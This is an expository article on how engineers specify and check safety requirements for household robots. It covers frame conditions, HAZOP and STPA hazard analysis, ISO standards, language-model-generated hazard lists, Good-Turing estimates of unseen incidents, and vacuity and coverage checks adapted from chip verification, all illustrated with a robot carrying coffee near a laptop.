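Software engineers meet this problem when they specify a procedure by stating what must be true before and after it runs. The specification for a procedure that moves 50 euros from account A to account B requires A to end with 50 euros less and B with 50 euros more. A program that also empties account C satisfies it. In *And nothing else*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter attribute the problem to having no way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". They returned to it in a journal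 article, *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (1995). Without such a clause, they found, specifications become long and hard to modify, especially in object-oriented programs, where new types of object inherit procedures from old ones. Anyone who adds a type with a new attribute has to go back and state that the old procedures don't change that attribute.

The rule that nothing else may change matters for safety because it makes engineers' omissions easier to notice. With ordinary rules, engineers list what must stay the same. If they forget to list the passport, the robot can soak it without violating anything, and the monitor reports nothing. With "nothing else changes", they list what may change. If they forget that the robot has to move a coaster, a harmless run fails and the monitor reports it, so an engineer will probably notice the mistake in the first week of testing.

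### The blanket rule for the mug

For the desk task, let AP be the set of predicates and C the set of predicates that the robot may change, here *held* and *placed*. The blanket frame condition, which a monitor evaluates from the first step of the run, is

⋀ over all p in AP but not in C: (p → G p) ∧ (¬p → G ¬p)

Whatever was true at the start must stay true throughout, and whatever was false must stay false, except for the two predicates in C. The other predicates in the desk vocabulary are *far*, *gentle* and *dropped*. At the start, the first two are true and the third is false, so the condition reduces to

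G far ∧ G gentle ∧ G ¬dropped

The engineers already had these three rules. The rule that nothing else may change covers only changes that the vocabulary can express, so it still allows the robot to pour coffee into the laptop.

A stronger version compares states directly. Every quantity the simulator stores for objects other than the mug and the robot must keep its initial value, as must the amount of liquid in the mug. This rule detects the spill if the simulator models liquid, and it covers the passport even if nobody thought to list it. But every run fails, because the coffee cools. A usable check needs tolerances, including a limit on how far an object may move before the movement counts.

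Tolerances do not help when the task itself requires large changes. To fetch a spoon, the robot has to open a drawer, which moves everything inside it 30 cm. The engineers could measure the cutlery's position relative to the drawer, and the same method works for trays and bookcases. They could instead exempt every consequence of a permitted action, but then if the robot were allowed to move a mug and spilled it on a laptop, the damage would be exempt too. They presumably want to exempt only the consequences that no successful run can avoid, and identifying those requires knowing the other ways to do the task.

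Boiling pasta warms the kitchen and steams up the window, so a robot cannot do it without breaking a rule that nothing else may change. The engineers can exempt these changes, but the rule then also allows the robot to leave the stove on after the pasta is done, as long as nothing burns.

A rule that the drawer stay closed throughout forbids a robot from opening it to take a spoon, even if the robot closes it again. The condition p → G F p allows such temporary changes. In a finite run, G F p requires p only at the last step, so the robot may change p as long as it restores p by the end. But a robot could then soak the laptop, wipe it dry and meet a condition that it end up dry, even though the keyboard no longer works.

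The rule also counts changes that other people make. If the person at the desk closes the laptop during the run, the monitor reports a violation even though the robot did nothing wrong. A robot whose planner treats the rule as a goal might even hold the laptop open. To count only the robot's own changes, the check has to compare the run with what would have happened without the robot. Research on penalties for changing the world has had to deal with the same problem.

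People also want some changes they did not ask for. Most owners would be pleased if the robot wiped up a puddle beside the laptop or caught a glass rolling off the desk. The blanket rule forbids wiping up the puddle and may well forbid catching the glass. A robot that stands still while the puddle spreads causes no change, so it satisfies any version of the rule that counts only the robot's own changes.

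Finally, the rule does not prevent harm from the changes it permits. The robot has to change the mug's position, so the rule exempts the position, and the robot may put the mug down half over the edge of the desk.

"Nothing else may change" is hard to use as a pass-or-fail rule for a whole household. It is more practical in a narrow setting, such as a tabletop with no people nearby, where the list of permitted changes is short and someone can test it.

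### Protecting the objects somebody named

Current robot benchmarks use partial frame conditions. The contact rule of Huang and colleagues, for instance, covers the whole scene but tolerates short touches. A task can also come with an instruction to leave particular objects alone. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes such instructions in LIBERO-Constrained, a benchmark that adds requirements to tasks from the LIBERO collection. Of its 49 combinations of a task and a constraint, 23 are spatial, such as keeping out of a region, and 11 are temporal, such as waiting or meeting a deadline. Another eight are logical, a family that includes doing things in a given order and leaving specified objects untouched, and seven combine several families.

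STeP is also the name of their control system. A vision-language model, GPT-5.4, translates the instruction into one STL formula made up of conditions that must hold throughout and goals that the robot must reach in order. Software then splits the formula into subtasks and attaches every lasting condition to each of them:

φⱼ = goalⱼ ∧ G χ₁ ∧ … ∧ G χₚ

Suppose a robot is told to put a bowl in a drawer without touching the plate. The robot opens the drawer, picks up the bowl and puts it in, and the rule against touching the plate applies during all three steps. If the rule applied only while the robot opened the drawer, it would allow the robot to knock the plate over while picking up the bowl.

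During a subtask, the controller looks 1.6 seconds ahead and chooses motions that follow a planned path while keeping the formula's robustness high. If the robustness of a lasting condition falls below a threshold, the system prompts the language model for a new plan.

Torshizi and colleagues compared STeP with SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model. They counted a run as a "safe success" if it completed the task and satisfied every specified constraint.

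| Constraints | Instances | STeP: violations | STeP: safe success | SmolVLA: violations | SmolVLA: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 23 | 26% | 74% | 48% | 22% |
| Logical | 8 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Temporal | 11 | 27% | 73% | 91% | 0% |
| Combined | 7 | 14% | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| All | 49 | 20% | 80% | 53% | 14% |

The perfect score on logical constraints is encouraging for rules about untouched objects, but it is weak evidence. The percentages for these two systems are consistent with one run per instance, which would mean eight logical runs, and the "untouched" rules among them have no separate score. On the combined tasks, the two systems violated constraints equally often, but SmolVLA completed none of the tasks, which shows why a violation rate should be reported with a success rate.

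STeP had an advantage because it read the objects' positions directly from the simulator. A better comparison is with a version of the same system that gives the controller a cost function instead of an STL formula. That version reached 20% safe success overall and 67% on the logical constraints. On a real arm, STeP also did better than this version in all four kinds of task tested, with the largest gain in handling fragile objects. So writing the constraint as a formula and keeping it active seems to help the robot obey it.

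These figures don't measure what happened to objects that no constraint mentioned. If the robot leaves the named plate alone but knocks over a bottle, the run can still count as a safe success. STeP offers some protection because its planner looks for a collision-free path and treats a held object as part of the arm when checking for collisions. This amounts to a partial frame condition on every object whose shape the planner has been given, whether or not the instruction mentions it. It would not stop the robot from tipping a mug above a laptop, because neither the mug nor the arm would hit anything. An instruction to keep the laptop dry might not help either, because the language model can only use predicates from a fixed library, which may not have one for wetness. Torshizi and colleagues name the fixed library as a limitation.

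## How safety requirements are found and listed

A library of predicates covers only the hazards its writers thought of, so a specification's coverage depends on how they searched. Engineers call a systematic search for hazards a hazard analysis. They turn each hazard they find into a requirement in plain language and then, if a robot can measure the relevant quantities, into a formula.

Many robot projects have no list of safety requirements. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) draws on ten years of testing at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the 25 or more systems that the team tested came without a testable safety specification. An unmanned ground vehicle did have one, and the testers found 22 of its 27 bugs only by checking its safety rules. A test that looked only for software crashes would have missed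 those 22 bugs.

For other systems, the testers wrote rules themselves, using manuals and the robots' normal behaviour. For example, some rules limited speeds and joint angles, and others required that the arm not hit the robot's own body. Testing against these rules revealed real faults. The ArduPilot drone software kept to its speed limit along each axis but exceeded it overall. Under a 5 m/s limit, for instance, a drone flying north and east at 4 m/s each has a combined speed of about 5.7 m/s. But manuals don't describe the places where owners use their robots, so rules taken from them are unlikely to cover things like coffee on a desk. The rule libraries of the 2026 benchmarks are another starting point, but they also reflect the particular scenes chosen for those benchmarks.

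### Guide words

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team divides a process into steps and writes down what should happen in each. It then lists each step's parameters, such as temperature or flow, and combines every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late". For every combination that describes a meaningful deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what already guards against it.

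On the desk, the robot should carry the full mug level to the far side and set it down with all the coffee still in it. Part of the resulting worksheet might look like this:

| Parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to person | less | The arm swings close to the person | The arm hits the person | distance |
| Grip force | less | The mug slips out of the gripper | The mug breaks | drop |
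| Tilt | more | The mug leans over the keyboard | Coffee runs into the laptop | none |
| Acceleration | more | Coffee slops over the rim | Coffee runs into the laptop | none |
| Resting place | other than | The mug stands half over the edge | The mug falls later | none |
| Contents | other than | The mug holds boiling water | A spill scalds the person | none |

The combination "more tilt" identifies the spill only because somebody listed tilt as a parameter. If the team had taken its parameters from the three existing rules, it would have examined distance, force and grip, and might have missed the spill. The method's origin in chemical plants helps, because flow is a routine parameter there. No coffee should flow out of the mug on the way, so "more flow" means a spill.

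### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the losses that people want to prevent. It has four steps.

First, the team lists losses, such as injury and property damage, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard at the desk is liquid reaching something it can damage.

Next, the team draws the control structure. The person gives the policy an instruction, the policy sends commands to the arm, and the cameras and the wrist sensor send information back.

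The team then takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. For the command "rotate the wrist", STPA's four standard questions give these answers:

- Not giving the command is unsafe if the forearm turns and the wrist has to turn the other way to keep a full mug level.
- Giving it is unsafe if it tips a full mug over the laptop.
- Giving it too late is unsafe if the forearm has already tilted the mug.
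- Stopping it too soon is unsafe if the mug is still leaning.

Finally, the team looks for reasons the policy might act in these ways. A camera at desk height cannot see into the mug, and perhaps all the training demonstrations used empty mugs. The policy would then not have learned to handle a full mug differently. The team therefore adds another requirement that the robot must either detect whether a mug contains liquid or treat every mug as full.

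Both methods find the spill, and both depend on an initial list that people write. STPA needs only a short list of general losses, and a team that has written "damage to property" has a reason to ask what could damage the laptop. HAZOP needs a longer list of physical parameters, so it is easier to leave one out. But with HAZOP, the team found the mug on the edge of the desk by changing one word, while with STPA they would find it only when they examined the command to open the gripper.

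### From a hazard to a formula

The requirement is now "do not tilt a full mug too far", and the engineers need a maximum angle. The mug is 8 cm wide and filled to 1 cm below the rim, so the limit is 14 degrees if it tilts slowly.

Acceleration reduces this limit. When the arm speeds up sideways at a m/s², the surface of the coffee settles at an angle of arctan(a/g) to the horizontal, where g is 9.8 m/s². At 1 m/s² this is 5.8 degrees, which leaves about 8 degrees for tilt in the worst direction. The worksheet's rows on tilt and acceleration therefore become a single STL formula:

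G (full → 14° − tilt(t) − arctan(a(t)/g) ≥ 0)

The formula needs a predicate, *full*, and two signals that were not in the original desk list. It also assumes that the coffee is still. Real coffee sloshes and can rise higher, so the engineers would have to test the limit with a real mug and probably lower it. They would also have to add an exception to let the robot empty the mug into a sink.

### Leveson's completeness criteria

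Engineers can also check a finished list against questions that apply to any control system. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) describes 26 criteria from the mid-1980s for finding missing, incorrect or ambiguous requirements. By 2000 there were about 60. They concern a controller's inputs, outputs and states, and several would expose gaps in the desk list.

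One criterion is that the controller should use all the information from its sensors. No requirement on the desk list uses the weight measured by the wrist sensor, and an engineer who asks what that measurement could be used for will soon think of the coffee.

Other criteria require a defined response to every possible input in every state, and to a given period without any input. The desk list does not specify what the robot should do if its camera freezes while it holds the mug above the laptop. Further criteria cover start-up and shutdown because, according to Leveson, most accidents happen then or during changes between operating modes. For the desk robot, one question is whether an emergency stop also cuts power to the gripper and drops the mug.

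Leveson reports that experiments on spacecraft systems of NASA and the Japanese space agency NASDA supported the criteria's usefulness in detecting important information that specifications often omit. Engineers also turned the criteria into checklists for projects including radar systems and the Japanese module of a planned space station, and found them very useful but hard to apply in that form. These results are good evidence that the criteria find real omissions, but they do not establish what share of omissions the criteria find. The criteria are also better suited to finding a missing response than a missing kind of harm. Leveson built many of them into a specification language so that software could check them or help reviewers check them. Other automated checks measure how much behaviour a finished list leaves open.

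A written list may make people worse at noticing what it leaves out. Leveson cites an experiment by Fischhoff with fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When the diagrams omitted some branches, neither novices nor experts used the missing information, although the experts could be expected to know it. In experiments on problem solving, people given an incomplete description did worse than people given none. A team looking for gaps in the desk list would therefore benefit from writing down hazards independently before reading it.

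### What the standards require

International machinery standards give examples of hazards but require designers to find the hazards of their particular machine. The basic standard is ISO 12100. Its draft second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), requires designers to identify all "reasonably foreseeable" hazards in every phase of a machine's life, from transport to scrapping. They must consider at least 15 tasks, such as starting, clearing a jam and cleaning. The draft adds unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to the possible causes of malfunction.

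The draft defines harm as physical injury or damage to health and, like the first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), excludes damage to property. A designer who follows either edition has to consider coffee that scalds the person but not coffee that ruins the laptop. According to a note in the draft, the same process can work equally well for property, so only the standard's scope excludes the laptop.

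The desk robot fits better under ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), has an annex listing significant hazards and a section on incorrect autonomous decisions. It includes property "where appropriate", so the laptop can count. It also states that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from collisions existed at the time, so engineers who choose a force limit such as 20 N have to justify it themselves.

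ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the standard's second edition, extends it to commercial service robots, and its scope is mainly limited to the safety of people. In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval.

New editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, appeared in 2025. Part 1 covers significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. The list of significant hazards in Part 2 grew from three pages to eight, according to IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls. Neither part covers a robot in someone's home. The scope of Part 1, as reproduced by ANSI, the American standards institute, excludes service robots and household products, and Part 2 excludes any application to which the public has access (ISO, 2025).

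ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals directly with hazards that nobody has listed. It covers harm that occurs without any part failing, such as when low sun blinds a camera. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers change the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive. They search for unknown ones with test drives and varied simulations, and keep watching for them after the vehicle goes on sale. They must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they do not have to prove that no unknown hazards remain, which would be impossible.

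The standard does not apply to household robots, but the same approach would work for them. The spill is an unknown hazardous scenario to engineers who have tested only with empty mugs, and it becomes a known one once someone imagines it or it happens.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can suggest hazards far faster than a committee. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, used one to build training data for a "guardrail", a model that predicts whether a proposed action is risky in a given scene. They took seven categories of risk from injury databases, and experts described 24 patterns by which such risks arise. The experts wrote five to ten examples of each pattern, such as watering plants that stand above a power strip. GPT-5.1 then wrote variants based on the category, the pattern and the examples. After manual checks, the researchers had 2,400 scenarios.

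The categories came from records of injuries, so none of them covers damage to property. A model prompted this way can produce hundreds of variants of water near electricity without including one where water damages a passport. The method has the same weakness as HAZOP because the model varies what people gave it.

Choi and colleagues tested guardrails on 329 real scenes, each paired with an action, and 179 of the actions were risky. A model had to judge whether the action was risky and, if so, name the type of risk and the hazard. GPT-4o compared the named hazard with the correct answer, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the yes-or-no judgement, with 58.4% correct. Calling every action risky would have scored 54.4%, and Gemini nearly did that, flagging 83.3% of the harmless scenes. The researchers' own four-billion-parameter model scored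 54.3%, with fewer false alarms. On a smaller sample, people were right 85.6% of the time and GPT-5.1 55.5%.

Naming the hazard was even harder than recognising that a case was risky. In the risky cases they had recognised, people named the right hazard 63.6% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 31.9% of the time. Even careful people seem to disagree about what is dangerous in a scene, so some of the models' errors may be matters of judgement.

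A robot also has to act on what it recognises. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens. They first showed a model a scene in which another robot was at work and asked the model to identify any hazard. An answer counted as correct if the model said "yes" and a language-comparison program found that its description matched the hazard. In a separate test, the model controlled the robot and had to give its next action. The model succeeded only if it chose the required corrective action and labelled the action's purpose as removing a hazard.

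The property-damage scenes resemble the laptop problem because they involve objects that water can ruin, such as a phone in a sink. In the results below, models received both the image and a text description of the visible objects.

| Model | All hazards: named | All hazards: acted on | Property damage: named | Property damage: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% | 85.7% | 35.7% |
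| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% | 55.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% | 60.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% | 20.8% | 0.6% |

Part of the gap may come from the strict scoring, which accepted only one action and one label. But Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard, so it could follow the format. Most of the wrong actions advanced the household task, which suggests that the models put the task first. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from only 100 examples. With images alone, it named 52.5% of the hazards and acted on 33.1%.

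Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then had one copy of the model spot hazards and pass its findings to the copy in control. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, this raised the share of hazards acted on from 19.7% to 32.5% overall and from 1.9% to 49.1% for property damage, but lowered it from 71.2% to 43.7% for fire hazards. Choi and colleagues found that the controlling model chose a suitable response 90.4% of the time when a guardrail's warning named both the risk type and the hazard correctly, compared with 28.4% when both were wrong.

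*RoboSafe* (2025) has a model write rules that a computer can run. The system starts with eight examples, each pairing an explanation of a danger with a short logical test, such as whether the robot is holding a knife. Before every action, Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieves the three most similar entries from memory and writes new tests for the situation. If any test detects a danger, the system blocks the action. For dangers that develop over time, the model fills in one of three templates: one action must come before another, follow it within a set number of steps, or follow it immediately. For example, "Turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on" uses the second template.

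With RoboSafe, robots in simulation correctly refused 89.89% of dangerous instructions, compared with 2.33% without it. They completed 89% of safe tasks, about seven percentage points fewer than without it. A rival system with human-written rules refused 25.33% of the dangerous instructions and completed 91.22% of the safe tasks. On long tasks with dangers that develop over time, RoboSafe produced safe plans in only 36.67% of cases, up from 10%.

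One instruction RoboSafe blocked was to pour water on a laptop. This harm is easier to detect than the spill at the desk because the instruction describes it. Nobody tells the desk robot to pour anything, so the 89.89% result does not apply to side effects.

Newer models would probably do better on all these tests, but a model's suggestions are still most useful as candidates for people to review, because false alarms are common. Nearly all the models that Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. If engineers turned every suggestion into a rule, the robot might not be allowed to do much.

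### When to stop looking

Leveson notes that the only truly complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. In practice, designers aim for a list that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in the respects that they and their customers care about. The search for hazards can still miss some, and a log of incidents can help estimate how many.

Suppose the operators of a fleet of desk robots have logged 200 incidents and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of these kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next incident will be of a kind not yet in the log:

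N₁/N = 12/200 = 6%

Here N is the number of incidents and N₁ is the number of kinds seen once. This works because we can remove any one incident from the log and check whether its kind still appears among the other 199. The kind is missing only if no other incident shares it, which is true of 12 of the 200.

If a kind of incident has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once in N independent incidents is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives p(1 − p)^(N−1), the chance that the kind is absent from the first N − 1 incidents and appears in the next. Summing over all kinds shows that, on average, N₁/N equals the probability that the next incident after N − 1 is of a new kind, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in N incidents.

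An estimate from a single log can still be far off. Its standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/N, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If N₂ is 8, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%.

The operators can use the estimate to decide when to stop searching. If a robot has one incident in every 100 deliveries, and about one in 17 incidents is of a new kind, it will have an incident of a new kind about once in 1,700 deliveries. If that is more often than the operators are willing to accept, they can keep searching.

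All this assumes that future incidents happen under the same conditions as past ones. If the robots carried only lidded cups while the operators kept the log, the 6% does not apply once they start carrying open mugs. A software update, a different office or a new safety rule can also change which incidents occur. The method also needs recorded incidents, and a new robot has none. ISO's 2025 draft cautions that having no recorded accidents does not guarantee a low risk.

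The estimate also depends on how people keep the log. If the person at the desk wipes up a spill without reporting it, the spill never enters the count. If the log has one case of coffee on a laptop and one of coffee on a passport, merging them into "spills" reduces N₁ by two, which lowers the estimate to 5% even though the robots are no safer.

Finally, the estimate gives every incident the same weight. It would be 6% whether the unseen kinds of incident were all scratches or included a fire. The operators have to judge separately how bad an unseen incident could be, and for that they need to know what the robot can reach, carry and switch on.

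## Measuring how much behaviour a specification covers

An incident log shows gaps in a list of rules only after something has gone wrong. Chip designers wanted to find such gaps earlier, and "Have I written enough properties?" (Katz, Grumberg and Geist, 1999) addresses this problem.

Chip designers can use model checking, which checks every possible run of a design against the formulas in its specification. If a formula fails, the model checker prints a run that violates it. If every formula holds, most model checkers report only success. In *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* (2001), Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues warned that an error can go undetected if no formula describes it. The designer has probably overlooked it too, since designers often write the specification themselves.

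### Rules that hold vacuously

The earlier rule G (pouring → over_tray) holds vacuously in any run without pouring. Vacuity checking detects this by changing the formula. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definition, which is that a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced by anything and the system would still satisfy it. In a run without pouring, replacing *over_tray* with "false" gives G (pouring → false), which is still true, so *over_tray* has no effect on whether the rule holds.

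Barnat and colleagues also use "vacuity witnesses", formulas that are true only when the original rule holds vacuously. The pouring rule has two: the robot never pours, and the robot is always over the tray. Engineers can use these to require that at least one test run includes pouring and at least one includes a moment away from the tray.

Two rules can also be consistent with each other but satisfiable only vacuously. In an example from the same paper, whenever a signal is on, one rule requires it to be on at the next step and the other requires it to be off. A system can obey both only by never turning the signal on.

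Vacuity has competing definitions. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel, 2010) shows that one designed for single sequences of events fails in logics that describe branching futures. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls a recorded signal vacuous for an STL rule if the rule's "if" part never becomes true in the recording. For example, a recording in which the speed never exceeds 100 is vacuous for a rule about what happens after the speed exceeds 100.

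Robot benchmarks now include similar checks. Peng and colleagues measure how much of a policy's apparent safety comes from never engaging the objects. Huang and colleagues report violation rates per trigger, which serve the same purpose for individual rules. Their aggregate figures are less informative on this point because they add up the counts for all rules before dividing, so a rule that is never triggered doesn't affect the result.

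All three desk rules pass a vacuity check. For example, if "true" replaces *dropped* in G ¬dropped, the formula fails at once, so the predicate matters. The check applies only to written rules, so it cannot reveal the one missing from the desk list. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) distinguishes vacuity checks, which alter the specification, from coverage checks, which alter the system.

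### Flipping one signal

Chockler and colleagues credit Hoskote and colleagues with the basic coverage check, published in 1999. It starts from a finite model K that satisfies a formula φ. Each state of K has a label that lists the signals true in it. The check picks one state s and one signal q, flips q in s from true to false or the reverse, and runs the model checker again on the altered model K̃(s,q). The states that φ covers with respect to q are those where the flip makes the formula fail:

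cover(K, φ, q) = { s : K̃(s,q) ⊭ φ }

If φ still holds after the value of q is flipped in a state, φ does not depend on that value. Either the specification lacks a rule or the design has a redundant part.

The same check works on a recorded run, such as a clean delivery of the mug with five signals recorded over six steps. *Near person* and *high force* are the opposites of the earlier predicates *far* and *gentle*. The specification still has the three original rules, and a flip counts as caught if it makes at least one of them fail.

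| Signal | Value at steps 1–6 | Flips caught |
|---|---|---|
| Near person | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 6 of 6 |
| High force | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Mug dropped | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Mug moved | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 of 6 |
| Laptop wet | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 of 6 |

The rules catch 18 of the 30 flips, so coverage is 60%. The last row shows that the laptop could get wet at any step without violating a rule. Adding G ¬wet(laptop) raises coverage to 24 of 30, or 80%.

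The engineers could reach 100% by also specifying the exact step at which the mug starts to move, but that rule would reject a harmless delivery that took one step longer. Chockler and colleagues object to the method of Katz, Grumberg and Geist for a similar reason. They argue that it requires a system to closely resemble the model generated from its specification, whereas a specification should normally be much more abstract than the system it describes.

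The engineers could also reach 100% without improving the specification, by deleting *mug moved* and *laptop wet* from the vocabulary. The rules would catch all 18 remaining flips, but coffee could still ruin the laptop, and no formula could express that the laptop got wet.

Adding signals can inflate the figure as well. Suppose the engineers replace the single force signal with seven, one for each joint of the arm, and give each its own limit. There are now 11 signals and 66 flips, of which the rules catch 54. Coverage rises from 60% to 82%, but the laptop is no better protected. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the list of signals.

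The result also depends on how many flips the check makes at once. A chip can return to the same state many times, and Chockler and colleagues define three kinds of coverage accordingly. Structure coverage flips the signal on every visit to the state, node coverage flips it on a single visit, and tree coverage flips it on any selection of visits. They separate the first two with a system that has one state, which repeats for ever and in which q is true:

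- F q ("eventually q") fails if q is flipped on every visit, but a single flip leaves plenty of other visits where q is true. The state is structure-covered but not node-covered.
- G q ∨ G ¬q ("q is always true or always false") fails after a single flip. If q is flipped on every visit, it is always false and the formula holds. The state is node-covered but not structure-covered.

Tree coverage includes both cases. The calculation for the mug is node coverage on one run, so it would miss some useful formulas. If the mug is at its destination for the last two steps, flipping *placed* at one of them leaves F *placed* true because *placed* still holds at the other. The formula would score zero even though it describes the whole purpose of the task.

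Rerunning the model checker for every state and signal takes too long for a large chip. Chockler and colleagues avoid this for node coverage by letting the model checker select where to flip a signal. They add two Boolean variables, one that triggers the flip at an arbitrary step and one that prevents a second flip. If the model checker then finds an error, the state where the flip occurred is covered.

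### Searching for forgotten cases

Flipping requires an existing design to alter, but *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) uses only the list of properties. It looks for "forgotten cases", situations in which the list does not constrain a particular output at a particular time.

Große, Kühne and Drechsler describe the search in *Estimating Functional Coverage in Bounded Model Checking*. Software turns the properties into a checker with a single output, which is 1 if a sequence satisfies them all. It copies the checker and gives both copies the same signals, except the one under analysis. It then searches for a case where both output 1 even though that signal differs between them at exactly one moment.

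On the desk, this search quickly finds two runs that differ only in whether the laptop is wet at step 4, and two that differ only in whether the mug has moved. The engineers want to leave the mug free to move, and Claessen's method lets them mark that freedom as intentional. With *mug moved* marked, 24 flips remain, coverage is 75%, and every uncaught flip concerns the laptop. Marking the laptop as intentionally free would bring coverage to 100%, just as deleting the signal did, but someone would have had to write down that the laptop may get wet.

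Große and colleagues object that a search without the design cannot show the engineer what the circuit does in a forgotten case. Their own check for functional coverage uses the design and tests whether the properties fully determine each output. It collects the properties that concern an output and inserts a switch that can invert the output's value. If the properties allow the inversion in some scenario, the check prints that scenario.

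The first example is a memory cell that stores one bit. The only property is that when "write enable" is on, the output at the next step equals the input. The cell satisfies this property, but the coverage check fails because the property doesn't specify what happens when "write enable" is off. The specification lacks a frame condition requiring the output to stay the same in that case.

Große and colleagues then ran 50 such checks on the seven modules of a small processor and found gaps in four modules. They added three properties, including one for the arithmetic unit's carry bit after a logical operation, which had been left unspecified. They judged other gaps harmless and excluded those states from the check. For example, the specification left it to programmers to keep the program counter from running past the last address, 2047. After these changes, the processor reached 100% coverage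 outside the excluded states.

A robot specification should not determine every output, because that would prescribe a single path for the arm. But checking whether the specification determines an output makes sense for signals with only one acceptable value. For example, the laptop should stay dry whatever path the arm takes.

In *A Guiding Coverage Metric for Formal Verification*, Haedicke, Große and Drechsler group a circuit's behaviour into classes and report the share that the properties determine. Engineers can use this figure to track their progress, which a yes-or-no check for each output does not show. For a simple unit that adds or multiplies two 32-bit numbers, the 2⁶⁵ possible inputs reduce to two classes. The existing properties for a memory management unit covered 42.3% of its behaviour.

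The metric also reduces the score when a property relies on an internal signal that no other property determines. One small memory circuit passed the earlier yes-or-no check but scored 50%, because one of its three properties used a parity bit that no property specified. Adding two properties that specified the parity bit raised the score to 100%. The tilt rule for the mug has the same weakness. It applies only when *full* is true, so it protects the laptop only if something else ensures that *full* is correct.

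### Completeness before there is a design

Barnat and colleagues measure completeness when engineers have only requirements. The engineers sort them into assumptions about the environment, required behaviour and forbidden behaviour. The assumptions allow a range of behaviour, and software estimates how much of it the other two groups describe.

The method translates the assumptions and requirements into automata, which are graphs with labelled edges. A label might be "landing, speed not above 200 mph". Since runs can be endless, the method considers only paths that visit each point of the graph at most twice. For each path through the assumptions, it finds the best match among the requirements and compares the two edge by edge. An edge scores 0 if the labels contradict each other. Otherwise, the score is the share of conditions in the requirement's label that also appear in the assumption's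 label, so a requirement label "a and d" scores 0.5 against an assumption label "a". Coverage is the average edge score for each path, averaged over all paths.

They tried this on 13 requirements for landing an aeroplane, written by a requirements engineer. After they removed two requirements that conflicted with others and two that followed from others, the remaining nine had a coverage of 0%. The software tested simple, randomly generated formulas and, in each round, suggested the one that raised coverage most. Somebody still had to decide whether to require or forbid the suggested behaviour. Later, Barnat and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software for translating formulas into automata.

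| Suggested formula | Decision | Coverage | Coverage with the second translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plane never lands | forbid | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| At some point the plane flies faster than 200 mph and is not landing | require | 39.4% | 35.0% |
| At some point landing does not begin until the plane is on the ground or has slowed to 200 mph | require | 54.9% | 61.1% |

The engineer stopped there because further suggestions added almost nothing. The second suggestion was informative because the original requirements described only what happens after landing begins. Both translators led to the same three suggestions in the same order, but the percentages differed by up to six points, so the suggestions are more trustworthy than the score.

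All the suggestions used the five propositions already in the requirements, which concern height, speed, landing and the undercarriage, so the method could not have suggested a rule about fuel or another plane on the runway. In the desk example, it might suggest new combinations of distance, force and grip, but not a rule about coffee.

The method is also slow. Just checking ten complicated requirements from Honeywell for contradictions took about 59 hours. Barnat and colleagues did not test completeness on real industrial requirements, which would have meant writing new sets with separate assumptions.

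### From circuits to learned policies

Some of these methods apply directly to robots. Vacuity checks need only recorded runs, and a search for forgotten cases needs only formulas, so neither depends on how the policy works. Flipping signals in a model is harder to apply to robots.

Coverage is hard to measure for a learned policy in a physical scene, first because there is no finite model for a model checker to search. Engineers can instead flip signals in recorded runs, as in the mug example, but the result describes only those runs. A rule that applies only when the robot opens a drawer adds nothing to the measured coverage if no recorded run includes a drawer.

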